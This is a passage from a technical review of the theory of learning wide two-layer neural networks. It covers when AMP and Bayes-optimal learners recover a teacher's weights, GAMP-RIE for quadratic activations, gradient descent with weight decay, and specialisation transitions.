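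The exponent matters through J, the mean square of E[z² − 1 | y], because AMP's threshold is 1/J. For small λ,

E[z² − 1 | y] ≈ √λ·ν₁·y + (λ/2)·ν₂·(y² − 1) + …

If ν₁ is not zero, larger labels go with larger (or smaller) values of z², and an algorithm can use the labels directly. If ν₁ = 0, the labels have no such tendency on average. The algorithm has to rely on their squares, in which the signal is much weaker. Keeping only the first term that does not vanish gives J ≈ λ^β⋆·ν²/β⋆!, where ν is the first non-zero ν_β, so the AMP threshold is

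n/d ≈ β⋆!/(ν²·λ^β⋆)

Defilippis and colleagues prove this limit for even activations with finite β⋆.

They also prove that an unlimited learner beats chance with n/d of order 1/λ, whatever the value of β⋆. For small λ, the free entropy is approximately

Φ(m) ≈ ½[(n/d)·λ·Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!) m^ℓ + m + ln(1 − m)]

All Hermite coefficients contribute to the sum. If μ₂ = 0, the sum is too flat near overlap m = 0 to create a slope there, but it can still produce a high maximum at large m.

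Two examples show the size of the effect. For the scaled degree-2 polynomial (z² − 1)/√2, the optimal learner and AMP have the same threshold, n/d = 0.5/λ. For the scaled degree-4 polynomial, the sum is m⁴. The global maximum of the free entropy then moves away from zero at n/d ≈ 1.98/λ, where the optimal overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.81, but AMP's threshold is n/d = 1/(32λ²). With λ = 1/10,000, learning the degree-2 neuron requires n/d = 5,000 with either method, while learning the degree-4 neuron requires about 20,000 with the optimal learner and about 3.1 million with AMP.

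### The other neurons as noise

A network can have the same gap when its labels contain hardly any noise. From the point of view of the first neuron, the label is

y = σ(z₁)/√k + [σ(z₂) + … + σ(z_k)]/√k + noise of variance Δ

A student with no information about the other k − 1 neurons cannot predict the sum in brackets. By the central limit theorem, this sum divided by √k is approximately Gaussian for large k, with a variance close to one. The first neuron contributes a variance of only 1/k. When Δ is small, finding it is therefore like finding a single neuron with signal-to-noise ratio λ ≈ 1/k.

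The main theorem of Defilippis and colleagues on networks is that, if σ is even and β⋆ is finite, AMP begins to learn when n/d is of order k^β⋆. An even activation gives no information about the sign of any neuron's input, so there is no average direction to learn first. As soon as AMP does better than chance, it learns about all the teacher's neurons at once and so specialises. The theorem uses a slightly weaker notion of specialisation than one-to-one alignment, in which the student must learn something about the teacher's weights beyond their average.

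An optimal learner needs n/d of order k only, according to a heuristic calculation. It can do better than the comparison with a noisy neuron suggests, because the other neurons are not really noise. A student that knows all of them can predict their contribution exactly. In the noise-free case, the free entropy per neuron near perfect overlap is approximately

½(1 − n/(dk)) ln(1 − q_s)

plus a constant. Apart from the factor k, it has the same form as for phase retrieval, and it rises to infinity when n/d exceeds k. One noise-free sample per hidden weight is then enough to determine the network. The committee machine needs more samples per weight, since each of its labels is a single bit.

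Take a teacher with k = 100 neurons and the degree-4 activation

σ(z) = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24

This has β⋆ = 2 and ν₂ = 192/24 = 8, so the AMP threshold for nearly noise-free labels is

n/d ≈ 2k²/64 = k²/32 ≈ 310

For the optimal learner, the free entropy per neuron is ½[q_s + ln(1 − q_s) − (n/(dk)) ln(1 − q_s⁴)]. It is largest at q_s = 0 when n/d is below 100, and at perfect overlap when n/d is above 100. According to these formulas, no learner does better than chance up to n/d = 100. Between 100 and about 310, the data determine all the weights, but AMP still does no better than chance. For d = 10,000, learning the weights requires one million samples in principle and about 3.1 million with AMP. A single neuron with permanent noise at λ = 1/100 would need n/d ≈ 198 even in principle, so learning all the neurons together roughly halves the requirement.

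The figure of 310 is only a rough guide, because both formulas hold in the limit of large k. At k = 100, the sum over the other 99 neurons is still far from Gaussian, with a skewness of about 1.5, because this activation occasionally produces very large outputs. At k = 10,000, the skewness is 0.15 and the Gaussian approximation is much better. The two thresholds are then 10,000 and about 3.1 million, which differ by a factor of more than 300.

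### Activations that are not even

If σ is not even, the labels usually give some information about the average direction, and AMP can learn it at any positive n/d. Specialisation requires a larger n/d. For this case, Defilippis and colleagues assume the symmetric form of the overlap matrix and use a large-k expansion without strict control of the errors, so their results are not theorems.

Suppose that the student already knows the average direction, and scale σ to mean zero and variance one. To leading order, each pass of AMP multiplies a small q_s by

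(n/(dk)) · μ₂²/(1 − μ₁²)

The numerator is the strength of the quadratic part, and the denominator is the label variance left after subtracting the part that depends on the average direction. If β⋆ = 1, the factor exceeds one once n/d is a large enough multiple of k, and AMP specialises. If β⋆ is larger, μ₂ = 0 and the factor vanishes.

For ReLU, the factor reaches one at n/d = (π/2 − 1)k ≈ 0.57k. The threshold is the same for the even activation |z|, where it follows from the theorem in the limit of small label noise. The two thresholds match because max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 terms add up to a linear function that the student has already learned, which leaves a network with activation |z|/2.

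An independent calculation gives the same number. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, used the replica method for a network that outputs the scaled sum of its ReLU neurons. Their student draws its weights at a training temperature T, which plays the role of the noise variance Δ in the posterior, although the labels themselves contain no noise. Specialisation begins at

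n/(dk) = 0.57 + 2πT

so at T = 0.1 the student needs about twice as many samples as at zero temperature. Before the transition, the error stays at the 0.091 that remains once the linear part is known, because a number of samples of order kd is far too small to learn the quadratic part as a matrix.

Past the transition, q_s grows continuously from zero, and the error at first falls in proportion to the number of additional samples. Afanah and Rosenow contrast this with sigmoidal activations, which are odd apart from a constant. With these activations, specialisation appears abruptly, and the unspecialised solution remains as a metastable state. Their calculation describes equilibrium rather than training over time, but the continuous transition agrees with the prediction that AMP faces no large barrier for ReLU. It is doubtful that this carries over to networks whose width grows with d, since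 experiments on wide networks seem to conflict with it.

For β⋆ above 1, the heuristic analysis suggests only that AMP does not specialise while n/d is much smaller than k^(3/2). The exponent 3/2 probably reflects the method of calculation. The expansion neglects terms smaller than the leading one by a factor of √k. The leading term of the multiplication factor is zero, so the factor is at most of order (n/(dk))/√k, which stays small until n/d reaches k^(3/2). For the committee machine, the neglected terms are smaller by a factor of k, so the same reasoning gives k².

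The square of sign(z) is always one and its cube is sign(z), so every ν_β is zero. The sign function therefore has no finite exponent, and that k² is not an instance of k^β⋆.

| Activation | β⋆ | n/d that AMP needs to specialise, for large k | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|z\| | 1 | about 0.57k | theorem |
| ReLU | 1 | about 0.57k | heuristic |
| degree-4 Hermite | 2 | about k²/32 | theorem |
| tanh | 2 | at least of order k^(3/2) | heuristic |
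| sign, with majority vote | none | at least of order k² | heuristic |

The two theorems in the table concern only AMP. The claim that an optimal learner needs n/d of order k is heuristic for every network in the table, so the gap between AMP and an optimal learner has not been fully proved, even for networks whose activation is an even function.

Defilippis and colleagues leave open whether AMP's threshold is of order k^β⋆ for activations that are not even. If it is, the threshold for tanh would be of order k². They suggest carrying the expansion to higher order in 1/√k to determine whether AMP can escape between k^(3/2) and k², but expect the calculation to be difficult.

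## Quadratic activation: an efficient algorithm that reaches the optimum

Wide networks do not always have a hard phase. If the activation is σ(z) = z² and the hidden weights are Gaussian, a polynomial-time algorithm called GAMP-RIE appears to reach the Bayes-optimal error at every sample rate. As before, k is proportional to d and n to d², with γ = k/d and α = n/d². Cui and colleagues had left the best possible error in this regime as an open problem. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) solved it for the quadratic activation with the replica method and proposed GAMP-RIE.

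### Labels as measurements of a matrix

With a quadratic activation, the network's output is

f_W(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ(wⱼ·x)²/(d√k) = xᵀSx/(d√k), with S = Wᵀdiag(v)W

The labels therefore depend on the hidden weights only through the symmetric d × d matrix S. Since xᵀSx is the sum of all terms Sᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, each label is a linear function of the entries of S, with known coefficients xᵢxⱼ. Learning the network becomes a linear regression with d(d + 1)/2 unknowns, combined with prior knowledge about which matrices S are plausible.

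Maillard and colleagues set all readouts to one. Dividing S by k then gives S = WᵀW/k, whose eigenvalues stay of order one and whose average is the identity matrix I. Subtracting the average label √k and dividing by √γ gives

ỹ = (y − √k)/√γ = Tr[Z S⁰] + noise of variance Δ/γ, with Z = (xxᵀ − I)/√d

Here S⁰ is the teacher's matrix, and Tr[Z S⁰] is the sum of the products of matching entries of Z and S⁰. Statisticians call this problem matrix sensing. Each input gives a known matrix Z, and each label is a noisy measurement of Tr[Z S⁰].

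The matrices Z are hard to analyse because their entries are products of the same d numbers. But for a wide network, Tr[Z S⁰] is a sum of contributions from many eigenvectors of S⁰, so it is nearly Gaussian. The theory therefore replaces each Z with a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries, with variance 1/d off the diagonal and 2/d on it. This replacement would fail for a single neuron, because its label is the square of one Gaussian number.

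### One pass of GAMP-RIE

The name combines generalised approximate message passing with "rotationally invariant estimator", a method for removing noise from a matrix. The algorithm keeps an estimate Ŝ of S⁰ and a number V, the expected squared error of its predictions of Tr[Z S⁰]. Each pass has four steps.

1. Predict each measurement: ωᵢ = Tr[ZᵢŜ] − V gᵢ, where gᵢ is the residual from the previous pass.
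2. Compute the new residual: gᵢ = (ỹᵢ − ωᵢ)/(Δ/γ + V).
3. Use the residuals to correct the matrix: R = Ŝ + (2t/d) Σᵢ gᵢZᵢ, where 1/t is 4α times the mean of gᵢ².
4. Denoise: keep the eigenvectors of R, replace each eigenvalue by a shrunken one, and call the result Ŝ. Update V to match the expected error of the new Ŝ.

The first three steps are the message-passing half. To see what they achieve, suppose that the current estimate is wrong by D = S⁰ − Ŝ. The average of Z·Tr[ZD] over random inputs is 2D/d, so the sum in the third step points from Ŝ towards S⁰, and the factor 2t/d gives the correction the right length. With finitely many samples the correction is imprecise, and R misses S⁰ by a random matrix. As in AMP for one neuron, the term −V gᵢ keeps this error from building up correlations between passes. In large systems R therefore behaves like

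R = S⁰ + √t ξ

where ξ is a fresh symmetric Gaussian matrix. The labels have been converted into a noisy view of the whole matrix, with noise variance t.

The fourth step, the spectral half, uses only R, t and the known distribution of the eigenvalues of S⁰, and no labels. The better estimate makes the next residuals smaller and more informative, which lowers t in the next pass.

Each pass takes on the order of αd⁴ operations, because each of the αd² measurements involves a d × d matrix. Finding the eigenvectors adds only on the order of d³ operations. For d = 200 and α = 0.375, computing all the predictions takes about 600 million multiplications.

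### The shrinkage formula

The best estimate of S⁰ from R, its posterior average, has the same eigenvectors as R. With Gaussian weights, rotating or reflecting the input coordinates changes neither the distribution of S⁰ nor that of the noise. In coordinates where R is diagonal, flipping the sign of one coordinate leaves R unchanged, so it must also leave the estimate unchanged. But the flip reverses the sign of every off-diagonal entry in that coordinate's row of the estimate, so those entries must all be zero.

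Only the eigenvalues remain to be chosen. The optimal rule, which Maillard and colleagues take from earlier work on matrix denoising, replaces each eigenvalue λ of R by

λ − 2t·h(λ), with h(λ) = ∫ ρ(s)/(λ − s) ds

Here ρ is the density of the eigenvalues of R, and the integral leaves out a vanishingly small symmetric interval around s = λ.

The formula subtracts t·h(λ) twice, and a rough calculation for weak noise shows why. Adding a random matrix makes eigenvalues repel one another, which moves each of them by about t·h(λ), usually away from the bulk of the others. The first subtraction undoes this shift. The noise also tilts the eigenvectors, so each picks up some of the neighbouring directions. The value of S⁰ along a tilted eigenvector differs from the true eigenvalue by about another t·h(λ), and the second subtraction is needed because the estimate has to match that value. If R is pure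 noise, ρ is a semicircle of radius 2√t and h(λ) = λ/(2t), so the formula correctly shrinks every eigenvalue to zero.

The student can compute ρ and h without knowing S⁰, because the eigenvalues of WᵀW/k follow a fixed law when W is large and random. For each λ within the spectrum, one solves the cubic equation

λ = γ/(γ + g) − 1/g − t·g

for the complex number g with positive imaginary part. Then ρ(λ) is the imaginary part of g divided by π, and h(λ) is minus its real part.

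The remaining error is also known in advance. The average of Tr[(S⁰ − Ŝ)²]/d after denoising is

F(t) = t − (4π²/3) t² ∫ ρ(λ)³ dλ

and the fourth step sets V = 2F(t).

If the teacher's readouts are not all equal, only the eigenvalue distribution of S⁰ changes, and the algorithm keeps the same four steps. With readouts of both signs, for example, S⁰ has negative as well as positive eigenvalues. Maillard and colleagues derive the corresponding equations for readouts drawn from a general distribution.

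### Why the algorithm reaches the optimum

Let ε be the test error, which is 2 when the student has no data. Since ε = 2γF(t), two equations describe the progress of GAMP-RIE in large systems:

t = (Δ + ε)/(4αγ), then ε_new = 2γF(t)

The noise in the matrix view is proportional to the label noise plus the current test error, and inversely proportional to the number of samples. The algorithm stops improving when ε_new = ε, which happens when

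1 − 2α + Δ/(2γt) = (4π²/3) t ∫ ρ(λ)³ dλ

The replica calculation of the Bayes-optimal error gives the same equation, which there is the condition for a stationary point of the free entropy. In the hard phase of phase retrieval, the free entropy has two maxima, and AMP stops at the wrong one. For the wide quadratic network, Maillard and colleagues found only one solution at every parameter value they examined, so the algorithm has no worse solution to stop at there and reaches the Bayes-optimal error.

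The uniqueness is a numerical observation, but in the limit of small γ it can be checked by hand. With s = n/(dk) noise-free samples per hidden weight, the free entropy per neuron is ½[q + ln(1 − q) − s·ln(1 − q²)], where q is the overlap. This is the formula used earlier for the degree-4 activation, with q² in place of q⁴. Its slope has the sign of 2s − 1 − q and changes sign at most once, so there is never a second maximum. As a fraction of the error without data, the optimal error is

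- 1 for s below ½,
- 4s(1 − s) for s between ½ and 1,
- 0 for s above 1.

The hard phase of a single quadratic neuron, between 1 and 1.128 samples per weight, is absent in wide networks. Maillard and colleagues got the same curve whether they let γ shrink in the theory of wide networks or let k grow in the theory of networks with a few neurons.

They also ran the algorithm with γ = 0.5 at d = 100 and d = 200, with and without noise. The average errors over eight runs closely matched the predicted optimum, although these values of d are moderate.

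### What has been proved

Maillard and colleagues only sketched a proof of their replica formula. Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025) gave a full proof by a different method in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*. They first turn each matrix Z gradually into a Gaussian matrix G, through the mixtures cos(θ)Z + sin(θ)G, and show that the free entropy does not change in the limit of large d. Then, as in the proof for the committee machine, they build a continuous path from the measurement problem to two simpler ones, removing Gaussian noise from S⁰ and estimating a single number from a noisy label. Known results on matrix denoising give the free entropy at the end of the path. To derive the error from the free entropy, they give the student a small amount of extra information about S⁰ and measure how the free entropy changes.

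The theorem has two technical restrictions. It excludes γ = 1, where the proof lacks an inequality that controls random fluctuations. It also requires some label noise, so it covers noise-free learning only as a limiting case, although Xu and colleagues believe this requirement can be relaxed.

The answer is essentially the same for an activation with both a linear and a quadratic part. Xu and colleagues point out that the average of the products yᵢxᵢ estimates the linear part accurately once n is much larger than d. Subtracting this estimate leaves the purely quadratic problem.

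The theorem proves what the best possible error is, but it does not cover GAMP-RIE. Existing theorems establish the algorithm's two-equation recursion only if Gaussian matrices replace the matrices Z. Simulations support the conjecture that the recursion also holds for the original matrices. The claim that this fast algorithm reaches the optimum therefore still depends on that conjecture and on the observed uniqueness of the solution.

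### Perfect recovery and the number of unknowns

Without label noise, the student can recover the teacher's function exactly once the sample rate passes a threshold, and the recursion shows where it lies. Suppose that the error is already tiny, so that t is tiny too. If γ is below 1, S⁰ has k positive eigenvalues and d − k that are exactly zero. The noise spreads the zero eigenvalues into a narrow semicircle containing a fraction 1 − γ of the spectrum. In the limit of small t, only this semicircle contributes to t∫ρ³, and the recursion becomes

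ε_new ≈ ε·[1 − (1 − γ)²]/(2α)

The error dies out if the factor is below one, that is, if α exceeds

- γ − γ²/2 for γ ≤ 1,
- ½ for γ ≥ 1.

When α is above the threshold, each pass multiplies a small error by the threshold divided by α. With 10% more samples than the threshold requires, about 72 passes reduce the error by a factor of 1,000.

Counting the free parameters of S gives the same threshold. For d = 200 and k = 100, W has kd = 20,000 entries. Rotating the neurons among themselves does not change S, and these rotations have k(k − 1)/2 = 4,950 parameters, which leaves 15,050 free parameters in S. The formula gives α = 0.375, or 15,000 samples, and the difference of 50 is negligible on the scale of d². For k ≥ d, S has full rank and the count is d(d + 1)/2, or about d²/2.

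The student therefore needs fewer samples than there are hidden weights, and fewer than a method that ignores the rank of S. Ridge regression on the products xᵢxⱼ treats all d(d + 1)/2 entries of S as free, and without noise its best relative error is 1 − 2α. At α = 0.375, its error is still a quarter of the initial error, while the optimal error is zero. The difference comes from the spectral step, which uses the fact that half of the eigenvalues of S⁰ are zero. When γ is very large, this advantage disappears and the optimal relative error is also 1 − 2α, up to α = ½.

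### Why the neurons remain unknown

Recovering the function perfectly does not determine the individual neurons. For any k × k rotation matrix O, the weights OW give the same S as W, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. The two networks have the same output on every input, and a Gaussian prior makes them equally probable. Even with unlimited data, the posterior is therefore spread evenly over all rotations of the teacher's neurons.

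If a student is drawn from this posterior, each of its neurons is a mixture of all the teacher's neurons, with coefficients of about 1/√k. The overlap with each teacher neuron is about 0.1 for k = 100 and vanishes as k grows. So the student's neurons do not specialise, even when the test error is zero.

This ambiguity is much larger than the ambiguity in how the neurons are numbered, which a negligible hint can resolve. A rotation has on the order of d² continuous parameters, the same order as the number of samples, so no negligible hint can determine the rotation.

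With unequal positive readouts, one can rotate the rescaled rows √vⱼ·wⱼ without changing the labels. The rescaling absorbs each readout into the length of its weight vector. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) uses this to study stochastic gradient descent with a student that has no trainable readouts and adapts to the teacher's through the lengths of its weight vectors. Rotating the rescaled rows can change the prior probability of the weights, so the symmetry argument is less complete than for equal readouts. Barbier and colleagues nevertheless predict that, when the teacher has Gaussian weights, the student specialises only if the activation has terms above degree two.

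For weights of ±1 they predict specialisation even with a quadratic activation. Rotating a matrix of ±1 entries almost never gives another such matrix, so the prior can rule out nearly all rotated versions of the weights. *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance* (2024) studies the corresponding problem of denoising a hidden matrix XXᵀ when the distribution of X is not rotationally invariant. Its Monte Carlo simulations suggest that eigenvalue shrinkage is still optimal up to a transition. Beyond the transition, an estimator could do better by finding X itself, but this appears to be computationally hard. The absence of a gap for the quadratic network therefore depends on both the Gaussian prior and the activation. Barbier and colleagues have adapted GAMP-RIE to other activations, for which it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

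### Gradient descent from random starts

Maillard and colleagues also trained students by ordinary gradient descent. The teacher had γ = 0.5, equal readouts and no label noise. Each student had the same width as the teacher and started from weights drawn from the prior. Training minimised the squared error on all the data, without weight decay, until it converged. The input dimension was 100 or 200, with learning rates of 0.07 and 0.2.

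Gradient descent reached zero training loss, although the loss is not convex for γ below 1. A single run had almost exactly twice the Bayes-optimal test error, as a single posterior sample would. To test whether this was a coincidence, Maillard and colleagues trained 64 students from different starts on the same data and averaged their matrices S. By the (s + 1)/s rule, the average of 64 true posterior samples would have an error within two per cent of the optimum. The error of the averaged students closely matched the theoretical optimum.

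They conjecture that, without noise, gradient descent from random starts samples the posterior. Gradient descent only adjusts the weights to fit the data, and nothing obvious in the algorithm makes it reach each solution with the right probability. The evidence covers one width ratio and two moderate sizes, with averages over only two data sets.

Their heuristic explanation is incomplete. They suggest that any fitted S consists of a part determined by the measurements and an unconstrained remainder. The remainder varies with the starting weights, so averaging over many starts would remove it. But setting the remainder to zero gives the same answer as linear regression on the products xᵢxⱼ, which has a relative error of 1 − 2α. At α = 0.375 that is 0.25, while both theory and experiment put the averaged error near zero. Averaging must therefore preserve information that comes from the limited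 rank of S.

With noisy labels, averaged gradient descent was close to optimal for small α but worse for larger α. Maillard and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 to each neuron's input before squaring, which amounts to label noise of variance 0.26, compared with a signal variance of 2. Above α ≈ 0.3, gradient descent reached the same function from every starting point, so averaging no longer changed anything. With more noise, this happened at lower sample rates, down to about 0.2. A student that minimises the training error also fits the noise, whereas typical posterior samples have training errors about as large as the noise. Weight decay raised the error in these experiments.

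### Training with weight decay

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of all squared weights to the training loss. For a quadratic network, this sum is proportional to the trace of S, the sum of its eigenvalues. Penalising it pushes many eigenvalues to exactly zero. Weight decay therefore favours functions that a narrow network could represent, however wide the student is (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025, *The Nuclear Route*).

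Erba and colleagues study students with at least d neurons. Such a student can represent every matrix S without negative eigenvalues, so the training problem becomes convex when written in terms of S. Earlier work had shown that every local minimum of the original loss is global at these widths. They prove an exact formula for the test error at the global minimum. If λ is rescaled appropriately, this error does not depend on the student's width. The test error of gradient descent with d = 300 closely matched the formula.

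With noise-free labels and very weak weight decay, the trained student recovers the teacher perfectly but needs more samples than the optimal learner. The table compares three sample rates: the Bayes-optimal threshold, the threshold for this kind of training, and the point above which only one admissible S fits the labels.

| Teacher's γ | Bayes-optimal recovery | Recovery with weak weight decay | Only one fit left |
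|---|---|---|---|
| very small | γ | 3γ | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.256 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.4375 |
| 1 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a teacher with γ = 0.5 and d = 200, the optimal learner needs 15,000 samples and the regularised student needs about 16,900. The ratio between these sample sizes is largest for narrow teachers, where the student needs three samples per hidden weight and the optimal learner needs one. At one sample per weight, the optimal error is zero, but the trained student still has 89 per cent of the error it had without data.

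The same factor of three appears with noisy labels. For a narrow teacher and s samples per weight, the relative error after training approaches 3Δ/(2s) for large s at any fixed strength of weight decay, while the formula of Maillard and colleagues gives Δ/(2s) for the optimum. Both errors fall as 1/s, but the constant is larger for training because the regularised student has less information. It is not given the teacher's width or the distribution of the eigenvalues, and weight decay only favours small eigenvalues in general. In the experiments of Maillard and colleagues, by contrast, the student had exactly the teacher's width, and gradient descent recovered the function at the optimal threshold of 0.375 without weight decay.

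Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to narrower students and to the course of training. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They argue that at long times it behaves like training on unlimited data with added noise, which comes from the finite sample and from the labels. A student with fewer than d neurons can reach the same minimum as a very wide one if its width exceeds a threshold they calculate. This fits the result of Erba and colleagues that the best S has limited rank, since a narrower student can represent such a matrix. Below the threshold, training ends at a higher loss. The derivation relies on Gaussian measurement matrices and on simplifying assumptions about late training, which Martin and colleagues support with simulations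 but do not prove.

Both papers also report that adding data can temporarily increase a trained student's test error. With noisy labels and weak weight decay, the error peaks near the sample rate at which the student can no longer fit every label. For a wide student, this rate lies between 0.25, when noise dominates, and the value in the last column of the table, when there is almost no noise. Just below this rate, only a few matrices fit all the labels, and they also fit the noise. The Bayes-optimal error instead falls smoothly as α grows.

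## General activations: two competing solutions

A quadratic network is easy to learn because its labels depend on the weights through a single matrix. Other activations add parts of higher degree, which a student can learn only by finding the individual neurons. With d = 200, k = 100 and α = 2.5, the 100,000 samples are plenty for the 200 unknowns of the linear part and the 20,100 of the quadratic part, but far too few for the 1.35 million entries of the cubic part. The neurons have 20,000 hidden weights, so there are five samples for each weight.

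Barbier, Camilli, Nguyen, Pastore and Skerk turned this count into a theory in three papers in 2025. In January they described two solutions, one without specialisation and one with it, each with its own formula. In May they merged the two into one formula, and in October they extended the method to deeper networks. The theory covers unequal readouts, where neurons with large readouts specialise first, but its structure is easiest to see when all readouts equal one.

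### From overlaps to an error

The Bayes-optimal error is A − B, where A is the mean square of the teacher's output and B is the mean product of the outputs of the teacher and a posterior sample. To find B, start with one neuron from each network. Their inputs are two Gaussian numbers with correlation Ωᵢⱼ = wᵢ·w⁰ⱼ/d. Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated, and two of the same degree ℓ have mean product ℓ!·Ωᵢⱼ^ℓ. Summing over all pairs of neurons gives

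B = Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!) R_ℓ, with R_ℓ = (1/k) Σᵢⱼ Ωᵢⱼ^ℓ

where the constant term is left out because the student knows it. This is an infinite list of overlaps, but two numbers are enough to determine all of them.

The linear overlap R₁ is at its maximum, since αd² samples easily determine the d numbers of the linear part. For the other degrees, first suppose that the student has not specialised, so that each of the k² correlations Ωᵢⱼ is of order 1/√d. Their squares add up to an R₂ of order k/d, which stays finite as the network grows. Their cubes add up to at most order k/d^{3/2}, which vanishes, and higher powers vanish faster. An unspecialised student can therefore agree with the teacher on the quadratic part, but not on any part of higher degree.

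If the student has specialised, each of its neurons has a finite overlap q with one teacher neuron. After renumbering, these are the k diagonal entries of Ω, and they contribute q^ℓ to R_ℓ. For ℓ ≥ 3 nothing else survives. For ℓ = 2 the off-diagonal entries still matter, so the quadratic part needs an overlap of its own. Even two unrelated networks have R₂ = γ, so it is convenient to use q₂ = R₂ − γ, which runs from 0 to 1. The error becomes

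error = (μ₂²/2)(1 − q₂) + Σ_{ℓ≥3} (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!)(1 − q^ℓ)

For a single neuron, one overlap controlled the terms of every degree. In a wide network, q₂ can grow while q stays at zero, so there are two kinds of solution.

### The universal solution

Set q = 0. The student knows the linear part and can subtract it from the labels. What remains is the quadratic part, the parts of higher degree and the label noise. The higher parts are uncorrelated with anything the student can represent at this stage, and they are sums over many neurons, so they act like additional Gaussian noise. Their variance is

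H = Σ_{ℓ≥3} μ_ℓ²/ℓ!

which is 0.011 for ReLU and 0.103 for tanh(2z). The student therefore faces the matrix problem of the quadratic network, with label noise Δ + H in place of Δ.

Let M(x) be the fraction of the quadratic part that stays unknown when one sees the teacher's matrix through Gaussian noise at signal-to-noise ratio x. It is the denoising error F(t) of the quadratic network in other units, M(x) = γF(t) with t = 1/(γx), and it falls from 1 at x = 0 towards zero. The universal solution satisfies

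1 − q₂ = M(x), with x = αμ₂²/(Δ + error)

For ReLU with γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, solving these equations gives an error that starts at 0.091 and falls to 0.041 at α = 1 and 0.025 at α = 2.5. The error never falls below H = 0.011, however large α becomes. tanh(2z) has no quadratic part, so x = 0 and the error stays at 0.103 for every α.

The solution is called universal because it does not depend on the distribution of the hidden weights. M(x) depends only on the eigenvalues of W⁰ᵀW⁰, and for large matrices these have the same distribution for Gaussian weights as for weights of ±1. In this solution, the student adapts its hidden weights to the data, but only to match a quadratic approximation of the teacher.

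### The specialised solution and its price

A student with q > 0 predicts better, but far fewer weight matrices have a large overlap with the teacher. The free entropy balances the two effects. With Gaussian label noise, the formula of May and October can be written, per sample and up to a constant, as

Φ = −½ ln(Δ + error) − (γ/α)·C(q) − (1/α)·D(q, q₂)

The first term rewards accurate prediction. C(q) is the price per weight of an overlap q. For Gaussian weights it is

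C(q) = −½[q + ln(1 − q)]

as it was for a single neuron. D is the price of aligning the quadratic parts, and it is the only term in which the weights appear as a matrix:

D = ¼ ∫ [M(x) − M(x₂)] dx, from x₁ to x₂, where M(x₁) = 1 − q² and M(x₂) = 1 − q₂

Weights with overlap q already match on a share q² of the quadratic part, so the integral starts at x₁ and counts only agreement beyond that share. When q = 0, the integral starts at zero and the stationary point in q₂ is the universal solution. A stationary point with q > 0 is a specialised solution. If both exist, the one with the larger Φ has almost all of the posterior mass and determines the Bayes-optimal error. The specialisation transition α_sp is the sample rate at which the specialised solution's Φ becomes the larger of the two.

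The case μ₂ = 0 can be worked out almost by hand, because q₂ has no effect on the error and D drops out. Writing G(q) for the sum of μ_ℓ²q^ℓ/ℓ! over ℓ ≥ 3 leaves a function of one variable:

Φ(q) = −½ ln(Δ + H − G(q)) + (γ/2α)[q + ln(1 − q)]

For tanh(2z) with γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, this function behaves as follows.

- Below α ≈ 1.62 it has a single maximum, at q = 0.
- Between 1.62 and 1.76 there is another maximum at high overlap, but it is the lower of the two.
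- At α_sp ≈ 1.76 the specialised maximum takes over. The overlap jumps from 0 to 0.83 and the optimal error drops from 0.103 to 0.055.
- At α = 2.5 the specialised solution has overlap 0.93 and error 0.03.

The difference in Φ at α = 2.5 is about 0.056 per sample. With d = 200 there are 100,000 samples, so the specialised solution has about exp(5,600) times the posterior mass of the universal one.

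Even so, the universal solution remains a local maximum. For small q, Φ changes by

−(γ/4α)q² + μ₃²q³/(12(Δ + H))

and the negative square outweighs the cube when q is small enough, whatever the value of α. At α = 2.5, Φ falls until q reaches about 0.29 and only then begins to rise. Knowing a little about every neuron costs more than it gains in accuracy, while knowing a lot pays off. The same competition between a square and a higher power produced the hard phases of networks with a few neurons.

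Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, describe the jump from the viewpoint of one neuron. The rest of the network acts as noise on that neuron, and its signal-to-noise ratio with equal readouts is

α/(γ(Δ + error))

The neuron can be learned only if this ratio exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation. By their criterion, the threshold for the non-linear part of tanh(2z) is about 19. At α = 1.76, the ratio is about 17 if no neuron is known, so none can be learned. If all neurons are known with overlap 0.83, the smaller error raises the ratio to about 23, so all of them can be learned. Both solutions are self-consistent, and comparing their free entropies determines which one holds.

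### What the prior and the activation change

The prior on the weights does not affect the universal solution, but it does affect the penalty C(q) for specialising. For Gaussian weights, C(q) diverges as q approaches 1, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinite information. A weight of ±1 carries only one bit, so its penalty cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69. At q = 0.93, the penalty is about 0.87 for a Gaussian weight and 0.50 for a binary one.

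Binary weights therefore specialise with less data. For the cubic activation (z³ − 3z)/√6 with γ = 0.5 and Δ = 1.25, the formula gives α_sp ≈ 1.5 for Gaussian weights and 1.1 for binary weights. The error also drops further for binary weights, from 1 to about 0.19, compared with 0.65 for Gaussian weights.

Whether specialisation happens depends on both the prior and the activation. Rotation symmetry prevents a purely quadratic network with Gaussian weights from specialising. This symmetry disappears if the activation has a component of degree three or more, or if the weights are binary.

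| Activation | Optimal error below α_sp | Gaussian weights | Weights of ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| purely quadratic | falls with α | never specialise | specialise |
| quadratic part and higher degrees (ReLU, ELU) | falls with α | specialise | specialise |
| no quadratic part (tanh, cubic) | constant | specialise | specialise |

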